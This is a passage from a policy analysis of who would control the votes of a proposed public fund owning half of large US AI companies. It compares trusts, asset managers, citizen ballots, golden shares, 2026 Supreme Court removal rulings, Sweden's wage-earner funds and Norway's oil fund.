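A hands-off approach could also conflict with recovering the public's money. A congressional panel found this conflict in each of the car industry bailouts, according to Auto Remarketing's *Congressional Panel*. A fund that pays citizens would face the same pressure to intervene whenever a company's profits looked weak.

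### Trustees for AIG

The government tried to keep officials from controlling the votes from its majority stake in the insurer AIG. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent AIG up to $85 billion and required the company to hand over preferred stock convertible into about 77.9% of its ordinary shares. In January 2009 the bank created a trust to hold that stock for the Treasury's benefit and gave the votes to three trustees.

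The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the bank wanted to avoid a conflict between controlling the world's largest insurer and its other jobs of setting monetary policy and supervising banks.

The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) shows how much detail such an arrangement needs. The trustees had to cast all the votes together, by majority if they could not agree. If only two trustees were available for an urgent matter and they disagreed, they had to follow AIG's independent directors. The trustees could not join AIG's board or elect anyone to it who had been a senior official at the New York Fed or the Treasury within the past year.

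The trustees could vote as they chose on most matters, but the agreement required them to support four changes to AIG's charter, including one that let the Treasury's later investment rank ahead of the trust's own shares. They could not sell any stock without the New York Fed's approval. The bank appointed the trustees after consulting the Treasury, and when it replaced one, it chose a candidate the Treasury had recommended, according to the New York Fed.

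AIG's trustees had a fairly simple goal. In *Hearing on the Collapse and Federal Rescue of AIG*, Considine, Feldberg and Foshee (2009) testified to Congress that their duty was to vote in the Treasury's best interests with a view to maximizing the value of the stock. Trustees for an AI fund would probably also have to consider public safety, which is harder to measure and can lower the share price. The AIG agreement offers a partial solution. It included the New York Fed's nonbinding view that running AIG without disrupting financial markets was consistent with maximizing the value of the stock. An AI fund's trust agreement could likewise state that preventing a disaster protects the value of the fund's shares. This would give trustees a reason to guard against dangers that might ruin the company, but not against harms that fall mainly on other people.

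Verret (2010) discusses a bill that would have placed the government's other bailout stakes in trusts with independent trustees, as a buffer against political pressure. Congress never passed it. The AIG trust lasted only two years, so it offers little evidence about how trustees would behave over decades.

### Asset managers for federal workers

The Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement plan for federal employees and the armed forces, owns shares in nearly every large American company, including several AI developers. The U.S. Code bars the plan's board, its executive director, its members and all other government agencies from voting the shares. The private asset managers that run the stock funds, currently BlackRock and State Street, cast the votes instead.

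The U.S. Code also bars the plan's board, with a narrow exception, from ordering the executive director to put money into a specific asset. Without this rule, officials who could not vote against a company's directors might threaten to sell its shares instead.

Letting outside managers cast the fund's votes keeps politicians out of corporate elections, but it gives the managers more power. BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard are already among the biggest shareholders in Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet. Giving them the votes on another 5% of each company's shares would add to one of the largest concentrations of voting power in American business. A manager that received half of the votes at an AI company would have more power there than any other shareholder, although no citizen had chosen it.

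A fund could divide its votes among a dozen managers, or write its own voting policy for them to follow. A written policy, though, would return control of the votes to whoever wrote it.

### Votes for each citizen

If the shares belong to the public, citizens could decide how the fund votes. The fund would keep the shares, send each citizen a ballot before every shareholder meeting, and vote as instructed. BlackRock and Vanguard already let some investors choose among several voting policies, so the technology is not a serious obstacle.

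If citizens direct the fund's votes, low turnout could leave a founder nearly in control of a company that the public half owns. Individual investors in the United States usually vote less than a third of their shares, and people who own a few dollars' worth of a company through a fund would have even less reason to study its proposals. In the example of Sanders's levy, the fund has 50% of the votes, the founder has 30.5% and the remaining holders have 19.5%. Suppose 30% of citizens and four-fifths of the remaining holders vote. Of every 100 votes available, citizens would then cast 15, the remaining holders 15.6 and the founder 30.5. The founder would have 49.9% of the votes cast and need almost no support from other shareholders to win.

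The fund could restore its full 50% vote by voting absent citizens' shares in the same proportions as the shares of citizens who voted. But a small and possibly well-organized minority of citizens would then decide how the fund votes. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users would also be unusually well placed to campaign.

When Czechoslovakia privatized much of its economy in 1992, adults could buy a book of vouchers for roughly a week's wages and exchange them for shares in state companies. They entrusted about 70% of the voucher points to investment funds, and banks had founded many of the largest funds. As a result, a small number of fund managers ended up with most of the votes, even though the government had spread ownership across millions of people.

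### U.S. Steel's golden share

When Nippon Steel took over U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received a single golden share and no other stake in the company. U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, move production or jobs abroad, cut the investment it promised or close certain plants before agreed dates. The president can also appoint one director.

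The company's charter gives the right of consent to Donald Trump by name, or someone he chooses, for as long as he is president. The right then passes to the Treasury and Commerce Departments. Trustees, asset managers and citizens have no part in the decision, so this arrangement gives one politician more direct power than any other described here.

A golden share works even against a founder with 61% of the votes, because it doesn't depend on winning a majority. But its holder can only block decisions. If an AI company's golden share covered the release of new models, the government could stop a release but could not make the company hire more safety researchers. The drafters would also have to specify in advance the decisions it covers. "Releasing a model" is harder to define than moving a headquarters, since a company might use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing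 it.

### What corporate law can restrain

Private controlling shareholders face legal limits. In Delaware, they owe duties to the other shareholders, and a court can stop an unfair deal or award damages. *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder* (Kahan and Rock, 2011) found that federal law displaces most of these limits when the US government is the controlling shareholder, and puts little in their place.

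A companion article, Kahan and Rock (2010), explains why with a hypothetical case. Suppose the Treasury controls both a carmaker and a company that lends to car buyers, and it presses the lender to offer cheap loans to the carmaker's customers. This helps the carmaker at the expense of the lender's other shareholders. If a private investor did this, those shareholders could ask a Delaware court to examine whether the price and process were fair, and would have a good chance of winning.

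They could not easily sue the Treasury. Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, people can sue the federal government only where it has consented, and only in federal court. Congress has consented to three main kinds of claim that might apply:

- The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for wrongful injury, but exempts decisions that the law leaves to an official's discretion. Pressing the lender might be one.
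- The Tucker Act allows claims based on contracts, the Constitution or federal laws. It creates no rights of its own, so the shareholders would first have to find one somewhere else.
- The Administrative Procedure Act allows a court to stop an agency's unlawful action, but not to award damages. The government could reply that Congress had left the action to the agency's discretion.

Kahan and Rock consider the chances so uncertain that no rational lawyer would take even a clear case for a share of the winnings.

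The lender's directors are easier to sue, because they owe loyalty to the company and all of its shareholders, whoever put them on the board. Directors chosen by the government may tell their colleagues what the government wants, but they may not knowingly sacrifice the company's interests to the government's. Elson and Goossen (2017), in *The Government's giant shadow in the boardroom*, describe this position as troubling, since the government's aims may conflict with making money for shareholders. The directors could defend the cheap loans by arguing that angering an owner with power over their company would have cost it more. Delaware's courts have not settled whether that defense works. Kahan and Rock think the most promising approach would be to ask a court to block the loans as unfair, without trying to prove that any director acted in bad faith.

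Much of the influence is informal and involves no vote or written contract. A chief executive listens more carefully to a suggestion from an official who telephones if the government owns a third of the company. No rule about voting would prevent that call, and few shareholders would learn of it.

Kahan and Rock also reviewed nonvoting stock, independent directors, trusts and separate management companies, and concluded that none robustly protects the other shareholders. They saw two solutions, inventing better structures or selling the shares quickly, but a permanent fund could not do the second.

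Their standard is protecting private investors, though, and a fund meant to make AI safer would sometimes lower profits on purpose. Some of what they count as political interference would be the fund doing its job. But citizens need a way to tell such decisions apart from officials doing favors for their friends, and the courts would help them even less than they help shareholders, because a citizen who owns no shares would probably have no right to sue.

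### Full use of the votes under Sanders's bill

Sanders's bill includes none of these restraints. The fund's seven-member commission would cast every vote itself and manage the fund, in consultation with the labor secretary, to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't rank these goals, so the commission could justify delaying a model by citing public safety, or speeding it up by citing competition or solvency.

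The commission would also put its own representatives on each company's board. In his June essay, Sanders wrote of "an equal representation on each company's board", which suggests half of the seats. The bill's instruction to win as many seats as the shares allow goes further, because the fund could win a majority if few small shareholders vote. A majority would let the fund make decisions, not just block them as it could with half of the seats.

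The U.S. Senate bill would require the fund's representatives to advance the five goals even when they conflict with the financial interests of the company and its other shareholders, so the representatives would not have the divided loyalties that trouble Elson and Goossen. The bill would override the company's charter and state law, including the special duties of directors at a public benefit corporation. A fund representative at Anthropic could therefore put worker welfare ahead of the public purpose in the company's charter.

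Nobody could sue a representative, or challenge a board decision made under these rules, for advancing the goals. This would rule out much of the approach that Kahan and Rock found most promising. A shareholder could still claim that a decision had nothing to do with the goals and merely rewarded a political ally. But the five goals are so broad that the board could nearly always cite one to justify its decision.

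Some protection of this kind is necessary because, without it, investors could sue any fund representative who voted to delay a profitable product. The bill could have required more in return, such as a written explanation of which goal a decision served and what it was likely to cost.

The commission would have to publish every quarter, in a machine-readable format, how it voted on each matter at each company. Journalists and voters could see whether it had opposed a director or supported a merger, though not necessarily why.

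They would learn much less about what happens in the boardroom, where the decisions about models are made. The bill requires an annual report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, but another clause bars anyone who serves on such a board from being a commissioner. Read literally, these clauses would leave the report covering nobody, not even the representatives who did sit on the boards. This looks like a drafting mistake that Congress could easily fix. Even a corrected report would leave out confidential information that could move the share price, which would often include plans for unreleased models.

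### Sweden's quarrel over wage-earner funds

Sweden argued about a similar levy for almost a decade. In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, the country's confederation of blue-collar unions, proposed with two colleagues that larger companies should issue new shares worth 20% of their profits every year. The shares would go to funds that the unions controlled. LO had long pushed for equal pay for the same work at all companies, which held wages down at the most profitable ones and left their owners with extra profit. Meidner wanted workers to own part of that profit without taking cash out of the companies.

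The unions' share would have grown slowly, whereas Sanders's levy would give the fund half of a company in one step. Under the unions' plan, a company that earned 10% a year on its shareholders' capital would issue new shares worth 2% of that capital annually. At that rate, the number of shares would double in about 35 years, and the unions' funds would then own half of the company.

Most of the dispute was about who would vote the shares. Meidner rejected individual accounts because workers could sell their shares, which would disperse the votes. Employers and the center-right parties replied that union leaders would end up controlling most of Swedish industry while also negotiating wages with it. Some liberals would have accepted profit-sharing if each worker had owned the shares personally, but for LO that would have defeated much of the purpose.

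The Social Democrats, the unions' allies, repeatedly weakened the plan. The version parliament passed in December 1983 took cash instead of new shares, through a tax on high profits and a charge on payrolls. Five regional funds used the money to buy shares on the stock market, and each had to hold less than 8% of the votes in any listed company. The government appointed the funds' boards, with a majority of members to represent wage earners. Local unions could ask to cast half the votes on a fund's shares in their own company.

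Opposition continued despite these limits. Tens of thousands had marched against the funds in Stockholm that October, and during the parliamentary debate a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rude verse about his own government's policy. The funds bought a few percent of the stock market and behaved much like other investors. A center-right government abolished them after winning the 1991 election, and much of their money went to scientific research.

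Sweden's funds lost most of their power before they started and were still unpopular enough to be abolished within a decade. Meidner's opponents feared that unions would represent both workers and owners in wage negotiations, and Sanders's opponents could make a similar complaint about a government that both regulates companies and fills their boards. Sanders may have an advantage because his fund would pay individuals. Individual Swedes never received a payment from their funds, so few had a personal reason to defend them.

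### A vote to delay a risky model

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model that some of its researchers consider dangerous. A shareholder proposes that the company wait until outside experts have tested the model, and the board opposes the proposal. The public fund has 20 of the 100 votes, and the other holders vote 42 to 38 in favor of waiting.

| How the fund handles its votes | Result (for and against waiting) | Who decides |
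|---|---|---|
| Has no votes | Passes, 42 to 38 | Other shareholders |
| Votes with the board, as at Intel | Fails, 42 to 58 | The board |
| Copies the other holders | Passes, 52.5 to 47.5 | Other shareholders |
| Votes freely on core matters only, as at Citigroup | Passes, 52.5 to 47.5, because this is not a core matter | Other shareholders |
| Independent trustees who maximize value, as at AIG | Probably fails, 42 to 58, unless they expect a disaster to cost more than the delay | The trustees |
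| Outside asset managers, as in the Thrift Savings Plan | Probably fails, 42 to 58, if they all support the board | The managers |
| Citizens vote, with 30% turnout | Passes if more than one in six of those voting are in favor | Citizens who vote |
| Golden share covering model releases | The vote doesn't matter | The official who holds the veto |
| Full use of the votes for public safety | Passes, 62 to 38 | The fund's commission |

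The largest American asset managers have recently opposed nearly all shareholder proposals on social and environmental questions. Judging by that record, they might oppose proposals on AI safety too, but this is a guess.

Because the fund has promised to vote with the board, the proposal fails even though most of the other shareholders support it. But if the directors had chosen to wait and impatient investors tried to replace them, the fund's 20 votes would help the directors keep their seats. Always voting with the board therefore makes a company safer only if the board already cares about safety.

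Even if the proposal passes, the board can normally ignore it. The fund could stop the release directly if it held a golden share or if its representatives made up a majority of the board. The 50% stake in Sanders's bill might provide that majority, but a 20% stake almost certainly would not.

The bill also creates a problem when several companies are about to release equally dangerous models. It forbids the commission from using its votes at competing companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. If the commission ordered only one company to wait, its rivals would get ahead, but ordering all of them to wait could break this rule. The commission might argue that it had applied the same safety policy to each company separately, but the bill contains no exception for safety. Congress would need to add one or pass a law requiring every company to delay.

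## Who appoints, dismisses and instructs the fund's managers

Senator Sanders's bill would give half the votes in every large American AI company to seven commissioners. How they voted would depend heavily on who could dismiss them. Whoever can dismiss a fund's board can usually direct it, often without giving an order, because members who want to keep their jobs will try to work out what that person wants. In *Morrison v. Olson*, a 1988 case quoted in *A President Unbound*, the Supreme Court described this as the "coercive influence" of the power to remove officials.

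Even if a rule stops a president from dismissing a board, the president may still choose its next members, and Congress can rewrite its goals or abolish it.

### The seven commissioners in Sanders's bill

The U.S. Senate bill would create the Independent Commission for Democratic AI inside the Treasury Department. The president would nominate all seven commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, but only from lists written by two congressional leaders.

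| Seat | Who writes the list | Committee leaders to consult |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader | None |
| Vice-chair | House speaker | None |
| Labor | Senate majority leader | Senate health and labor committee |
| Fund management | House speaker | House tax committee |
| AI | Senate majority leader | Senate commerce committee |
| Privacy | House speaker | House judiciary committee |
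| Public safety or national security | Senate majority leader | Senate armed services committee |

The lists of names come from the majority leader and the speaker, who each lead the party that controls their chamber, and not from the minority leaders. For five of the seats, the leader writing the list must consult the senior committee member from each party, but can ignore the advice. For the chair and vice-chair, the leader doesn't have to consult anyone. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes this as choosing from "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress", which overstates how bipartisan the process is.

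The bill limits each party to four seats. If one party held the White House and both chambers of Congress, its leaders would still have to fill at least three seats with people from outside the party, but they could choose those people. Independents would count as outsiders even if they agreed with the majority party on everything. Sanders, for example, is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats.

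The lists may also be open to constitutional challenge, because the Constitution gives the president the power to nominate senior officials. The bill sets no minimum number of names, so a congressional leader could in effect fill the seat by listing only one.

Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the bill doesn't stagger them. If the Senate confirmed all seven in mid-2027, all seven seats would come open in mid-2032 and again in mid-2037. The president in office from January 2029 to January 2033 could then nominate an entire commission, while the president from then until January 2037 might nominate nobody. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, which avoids this problem.

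The bill's conflict-of-interest rules are strict about AI companies. Commissioners and their spouses and dependents could not own any part of a company that the levy covers, or sit on its board. Nobody who had worked for such a company in the previous two years could join the commission, and former commissioners would have to wait five years before taking a job at one. These rules would make it harder for the companies to capture the commission, but they don't address political ties, so a president's former campaign manager or a party's biggest donor could serve. Only one of the seven commissioners would need experience managing a large public or institutional fund.

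The chair would be much more powerful than the other six commissioners, because the chair alone would hire and dismiss the staff. The other commissioners would have to approve the choice of executive director, but the chair could dismiss that person without their approval. No employee could earn more than about $185,000 a year, far less than private firms pay people to manage large funds. The commission could borrow staff from other agencies for free, but those people would go back to agencies that the president runs.

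Two members of the president's cabinet would also have some influence. The commission would have to consult the labor secretary on managing the fund, but the secretary would have no veto, and the clause on voting the shares doesn't mention consultation. The Treasury secretary would estimate the value of companies not listed on a stock exchange. These estimates would affect how much Congress could spend, because the bill authorizes it to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs. If the secretary valued a stake at $500 billion instead of $400 billion, Congress could spend another $5 billion, perhaps just before an election.

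The bill's main defense against all this was for-cause removal, a rule that the president may dismiss an official only for stated failings, in this case "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

### The Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals

That defense probably no longer works. Sanders introduced the bill on June 18, 2026, and on June 29 the Supreme Court struck down the same words in the law that governs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices (*Trump v. Slaughter*, 2026).

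In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but didn't accuse them of any failing. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that he was entitled to do so. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone and that officials who use it act on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that Congress had relied on when it set up dozens of independent agencies.

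Roberts also made an argument about accountability that applies well to a public fund. If the president is in charge, voters know whom to blame when things go wrong. If Congress shields officials from the president, they often become more dependent on Congress. Sanders's lists would have had roughly that effect, since two congressional leaders would decide who could be considered. But voters choose a president on many issues at once, so a badly run AI fund might never cause anyone to lose an election. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Court was giving the president "unbridled authority" (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

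If a court applied *Slaughter* to the AI commission, it would probably strike down only the clause on dismissal and leave the commission with all its powers. The justices did this in earlier cases, and Roberts defended the approach in a footnote. The president could then dismiss any commissioner over a vote. Sanders's office complains that "fewer than a dozen Big Tech oligarchs" decide the future of AI, but his bill might let the president direct half of the votes at all of their companies.

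The president still couldn't fill the empty seats alone, because nominees would have to come from the lists and be confirmed by the Senate. But a president who was friendly with a company's founder could protect the founder by dismissing the commissioners and nominating nobody. In the earlier example, the fund has 50% of the votes, the founder 30.5% and everyone else 19.5%. If there were no commissioners to cast the fund's votes, the founder would have 61% of the remaining votes. The company might also be unable to hold a valid shareholder meeting, since the usual minimum is more than half of all votes, and the existing directors would then stay in office. The bill requires the president to nominate someone within 30 days of receiving a list, but sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

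The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes ways Congress could still limit a president's influence over a commission. One is to require a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present for the commission to act. Sanders's bill doesn't set one. Another is to require a supermajority. If five of the seven commissioners had to agree before the fund voted, at least one of them would have to come from outside the largest party. The president could dismiss commissioners who refused to agree, but the fund couldn't vote at all once fewer than five remained. A supermajority rule would therefore make it harder for a president to use the fund's votes, but a president could still prevent the fund from voting.

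Congress could deal with that by stating in advance what happens if the commissioners lose their protection against dismissal. For example, the law could require the fund to copy the other shareholders' votes from then on. In a separate opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given the independent agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would come to control them. Congress would know this before it passed a law creating an AI fund.

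### Whether voting shares is executive power

Supporters of the bill could argue that *Slaughter* doesn't apply. The FTC writes rules that companies must obey, judges whether they have broken them and sues them in court. The AI commission would vote shares, as any pension fund does, and would have none of the FTC's powers. The Supreme Court acknowledged that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and named the Boy Scouts of America among the bodies Congress has chartered.

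An older case counts against this argument. In the 1920s the government of the Philippines, then an American territory, owned nearly all of a coal company and 97% of a national bank. Its legislature had given the votes on those shares to a committee made up of the governor-general and the heads of the two legislative chambers. The two legislators elected directors without the governor-general, who refused to take part because he thought the arrangement unlawful. The US Supreme Court sided with him in *Springer v. Philippine Islands* (1928). The majority held that choosing directors for a government-owned company was "essentially an executive act", even if the government was only looking after its property like any other owner.

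The AI commission would use the government's votes to put its representatives on company boards. If that is an executive act, and officials who exercise executive power must be removable at will, then the commissioners must be too.

One weakness of the argument is that *Springer* interpreted the law that served as the Philippines' constitution, although the majority said that the same division of powers runs through all American constitutions. Another is that the case was about legislators casting the votes, and didn't settle whether other officials who cast them could be protected from dismissal. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that a private company doesn't start performing government functions just because the government buys its stock. This seems right about the company, since OpenAI would not become a federal agency if the Treasury owned half of it. But the dispute over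 the commission would be about the shareholder, a federal body using its votes to carry out a federal law.

The more power Congress gave the fund over AI companies, the harder it would be to keep the president from directing it. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". A fund that voted only to earn money for its beneficiaries could say that it was just managing property. Sanders's commission would push companies to delay products or protect jobs even when this cost their other shareholders money. That looks much more like regulation, so courts would probably treat it as executive.

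History also offers little guidance. In 1790 Congress created the Sinking Fund Commission, which bought back government debt and was perhaps the closest thing the early United States had to a public investment board. Its five members included the vice president and the chief justice, whom the president cannot dismiss from those offices. Slaughter's side cited the commission as an early example of independence. Roberts answered that the other members were cabinet secretaries, whom the president could dismiss at any time, and that the president could have removed even the vice president and the chief justice from the commission.

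### A place in the Federal Reserve

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court preserved protection from dismissal at one agency, the Federal Reserve. In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, after another official accused her of mortgage fraud. By five votes to four, the justices let her stay while her lawsuit continued. They held that a governor must get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, that courts can review the president's reasons, and that those reasons must meet a "substantial threshold". Roberts reasoned that governors would otherwise know that any alleged misstep could get them dismissed, and would think about that when they voted.

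Congress might therefore consider moving the AI fund into the Federal Reserve, as Norway's central bank manages Norway's fund, but the Federal Reserve's legal protection might not extend to this new role. The justices protected the Federal Reserve because they saw it as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States. Early Congresses set up those banks to keep the currency sound, and largely shielded them from presidents. In a footnote, Roberts warned that the decision did not mean Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", or only loosely connected to it. Voting shares in AI companies to promote worker welfare has very little to do with monetary policy.

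The move could also endanger the Federal Reserve's own independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*, and quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett on the "serious tension" between the two decisions. The exception rests on one vote and a particular history, so it may not hold if the Federal Reserve takes on a second, more controversial job. If a future court decided that the Federal Reserve had become an ordinary regulator, the country could lose an independent central bank as well as an independent AI fund.

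A president who can't dismiss governors can still wait for vacancies and fill them. Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook* notes that the Senate confirmed Trump's nominee, Kevin Warsh, as chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, about six weeks before the ruling. A president may also be able to close an institution they can't control. The president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and private shareholders chose the rest. Andrew Jackson, who hated the bank, vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832, and it did not survive as a national institution.

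### A trust outside the government

The other possibility is to take the fund out of the government altogether. Congress did this with railroad pensions in 2001, when it created the National Railroad Retirement Investment Trust to invest railroad workers' pension money in stocks as well as government bonds. According to the Railroad Retirement Board's *Facts About the National Railroad Retirement Investment Trust* (2026), the pension system had $31.1 billion at the end of 2025, up from $20.7 billion when the trust began. The trust had also sent $35.9 billion in earnings to the Treasury to pay pensions.

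The trust's founding law, which the Railroad Retirement Board publishes, makes it a private trust instead of a federal agency. Railroad unions choose three of its seven trustees, railroad companies choose three, and those six choose the seventh. Only the group that chose a trustee can remove them, so the president can't dismiss any of the trustees. Trustees serve staggered three-year terms and stay on until their successors arrive. If a group can't agree on a trustee within 60 days, a federal court can appoint an umpire to decide.

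The rule about dismissal still holds here, since the unions can presumably direct their three trustees and the companies theirs. But neither side has four votes, and the trustees must agree unanimously on the investment guidelines. Both sides also want good returns. The Congressional Research Service's *Railroad Retirement Board* (2022) explains that a payroll tax on railroads and their workers rises automatically when the system's assets fall too low relative to the pensions it pays. The employers' rate can rise from 8.2% of wages to 22.1%, so a railroad that sent an incompetent trustee to the board would eventually pay more tax.

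An AI fund would have trouble copying this. Railroad workers and railroads are organized groups with money at stake, but the beneficiaries of an AI fund would be the whole population. Giving unions three seats would leave out most Americans, who don't belong to one. Letting AI companies choose three trustees, as the railroads do, would give them seats on the board of the fund that was supposed to oversee them. Congress could let other bodies choose trustees, such as state pension funds or universities, but each would have interests of its own.

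If federal officials chose the trustees instead, a court might treat the fund as part of the government even if the law called it private. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the passenger railroad Amtrak was part of the government for free-speech purposes, although the law that created it said it was not an agency. The Court reasoned that the government had set up Amtrak for public ends and appointed most of its directors. If the trustees were truly private but used the fund's votes to advance public policy, challengers could argue that Congress had given government power to unaccountable people.

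The railroad trustees avoid most of these problems because they don't try to control companies. The law requires them to cast votes solely in the interest of pensioners, and the outside managers who vote the shares must certify every year that they have done so. The trustees must also spread investments to avoid "disproportionate influence over a particular industry or firm". A fund that owned half of every large AI company would break that rule. So the railroad trust is a good model for a passive AI fund with small stakes, but a weak one for a fund meant to slow the companies down.

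### Politicians on fund boards

Some evidence suggests that it matters who sits on these boards. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) examined 2,662 investments that 29 sovereign wealth funds made between 1984 and 2007. Funds that involved politicians in their management were much more likely to invest at home than funds that used outside managers. They also tended to buy into industries whose share prices then fell relative to profits, which suggests they overpaid.

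Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2018), in *Political Representation and Governance*, studied how roughly 200 American public pension funds invested in private equity (stakes in companies that are not on the stock market). Boards with more state officials earned lower returns, although these officials had fairly strong financial backgrounds. Part of the gap came from investments that looked politically convenient, and the gap was larger where officials had received more campaign money from the finance industry. Boards dominated by members elected by workers and pensioners also earned lower returns, apparently because those members had less financial experience, but the shortfall was smaller.

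*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) is the study closest to the case of an AI fund. It covers about a thousand purchases of shares in listed companies. When a sovereign wealth fund bought shares, the company's share price usually rose, but by less than when a comparable private investor did. This gap was larger when the fund took a seat on the board, and when a fund under tight government control bought a bigger stake. The companies' profitability and sales growth declined over the three years after the purchase.

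These correlations have other possible explanations. A country that wants its fund to develop local industry may both put ministers on the board and invest at home, so the ministers may not be the cause of the home investment. A fund may also ask for a board seat because it already expects trouble at the company. This is less of a problem in the pension study, because state laws often fixed the makeup of the boards decades before the poor returns of the 2000s. But states that wrote such laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect returns, such as how much corruption they tolerate.

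Two further differences limit how far these studies apply to Sanders's commission. Most of the harm they find comes from choosing bad investments, whereas his commission would receive its shares under the law and have little to choose. Its members would also be political appointees, not serving politicians, and the pension study counts outsiders appointed by politicians separately from state officials. The findings on board seats apply better, but they measure only financial performance, which a fund might give up for safety. At the $7 trillion that Sanders's office projects, each percentage point of lost return would cost the public $70 billion a year. That loss might be reasonable if it prevented a disaster, but it would be very hard to justify if it resulted from doing favors.

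### One goal or five

Americans argued about government ownership of shares long before AI. The Social Security Act of 1935 created old-age pensions funded by a payroll tax, and planners expected that for decades the tax would bring in more than the pensions cost. They projected a reserve of $47 billion by 1980, which was more than the federal debt at the time. The law let the reserve hold only federal or federally guaranteed bonds, but a reserve that large might have run out of bonds to buy.

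An essay on Sanders's bill, published by the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, recounts the dispute that followed. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers opposed any purchase of private stocks. So did Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported Social Security but feared that such a large portfolio would give Washington too much power over business. He questioned Arthur Altmeyer, the second chair of the Social Security Board, about where the money would go. Some New Deal supporters were also worried. The reserve stayed in Treasury securities, and by 1939 Congress had largely given up the plan for a huge reserve and turned to paying pensions out of current taxes.

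Keeping the Social Security reserve out of stocks avoided the control problem, because there were no shares to vote, but it also gave up the higher returns that stocks have usually earned. When President Bill Clinton proposed in 1999 to put part of the reserve into stocks, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, objected that nobody could keep politics out of the investment decisions, and Congress didn't pass the plan. In 2001 Congress allowed the much smaller railroad trust to buy stocks, under private trustees who had one purpose.

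A board with one purpose is much easier to judge. The people who drafted the railroad law assumed that the trust would earn 8% a year, and from 2003 to 2021 it averaged 8.92%, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anyone can compare the trust's return with that assumption, or with the returns of the stock and bond markets over the same years. If the trust had earned 5% while similar funds earned 9%, the unions and railroads would have had good reason to replace their trustees.

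Sanders's commission would have five unranked goals: safety, worker welfare, financial solvency, competition and the environment. Suppose it is deciding whether to delay a new model, and everyone agrees on the likely effects. The delay would gain three points on safety and one on worker welfare, lose two on solvency and one on competition, and make no difference to the environment. If the goals count equally, the total is plus one and the commission should vote for the delay. If solvency counts double, the total is minus one and it should vote against. Either vote would follow the law, and nobody could use later results to show that the commissioners had chosen wrongly.

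This vagueness would have been a problem even if commissioners could be removed only for cause, because it is hard to prove neglect of a duty that permits almost anything. Since they can be removed at will, it mostly helps the president, who could dismiss commissioners until the rest voted as the White House wished and then cite whichever of the five goals fitted the result.

Canada's public pension fund, CPP Investments, has a narrower mandate and stronger legal protection. It manages more than C$700 billion, and by law it must seek the best return it can without undue risk of loss. According to the Hoover essay, the fund's own board appoints its managers, rather than elected officials, and changing its law takes broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. The United States has no simple equivalent to that requirement, since any Congress can repeal an ordinary law that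 an earlier one passed.

However, a mandate to maximize returns would defeat much of the purpose of Sanders's fund. Congress could keep safety in the mandate and still make it possible to check whether the fund complies. For example, it could rank the five goals, or require the fund to vote against any director who had approved the release of a model without outside testing. The bill already requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter, so anyone could compare them with a list of models released without such testing.

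## Management at arm's length from politicians: Norway's fund

Norway's parliament and finance ministry decide in advance, and in public, what the country's oil fund is for and how much risk it can take. Managers at the central bank, rather than politicians, then choose which companies to invest in and vote the fund's shares. Norwegians describe this as keeping the fund at arm's length from politics.

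Norway's fund is large enough to tempt any government. It received its first oil money in 1996, and by the end of September 2026 it held 22,014 billion kroner, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.2 trillion, or almost 4 million kroner for each Norwegian. The *Executive summary* of the Norwegian government's 2026 report to parliament on the fund estimates that the fund will pay for about 27% of this year's central government budget.

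### From parliament down to the managers

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Voters | Approves the main rules on risk, ethics and spending |
| Ministry of Finance | The government of the day | Writes the mandate and the ethical guidelines, and picks the index |
| Executive board of Norges Bank, the central bank | The government | Sets the bank's policies for the fund; decided on ethical exclusions until November 2025 |
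| Norges Bank Investment Management | The executive board hires its chief executive | Buys and sells investments, votes the shares and meets companies |
| Council on Ethics | The ministry, from names the bank proposes | Investigates companies; recommended exclusions until November 2025 |

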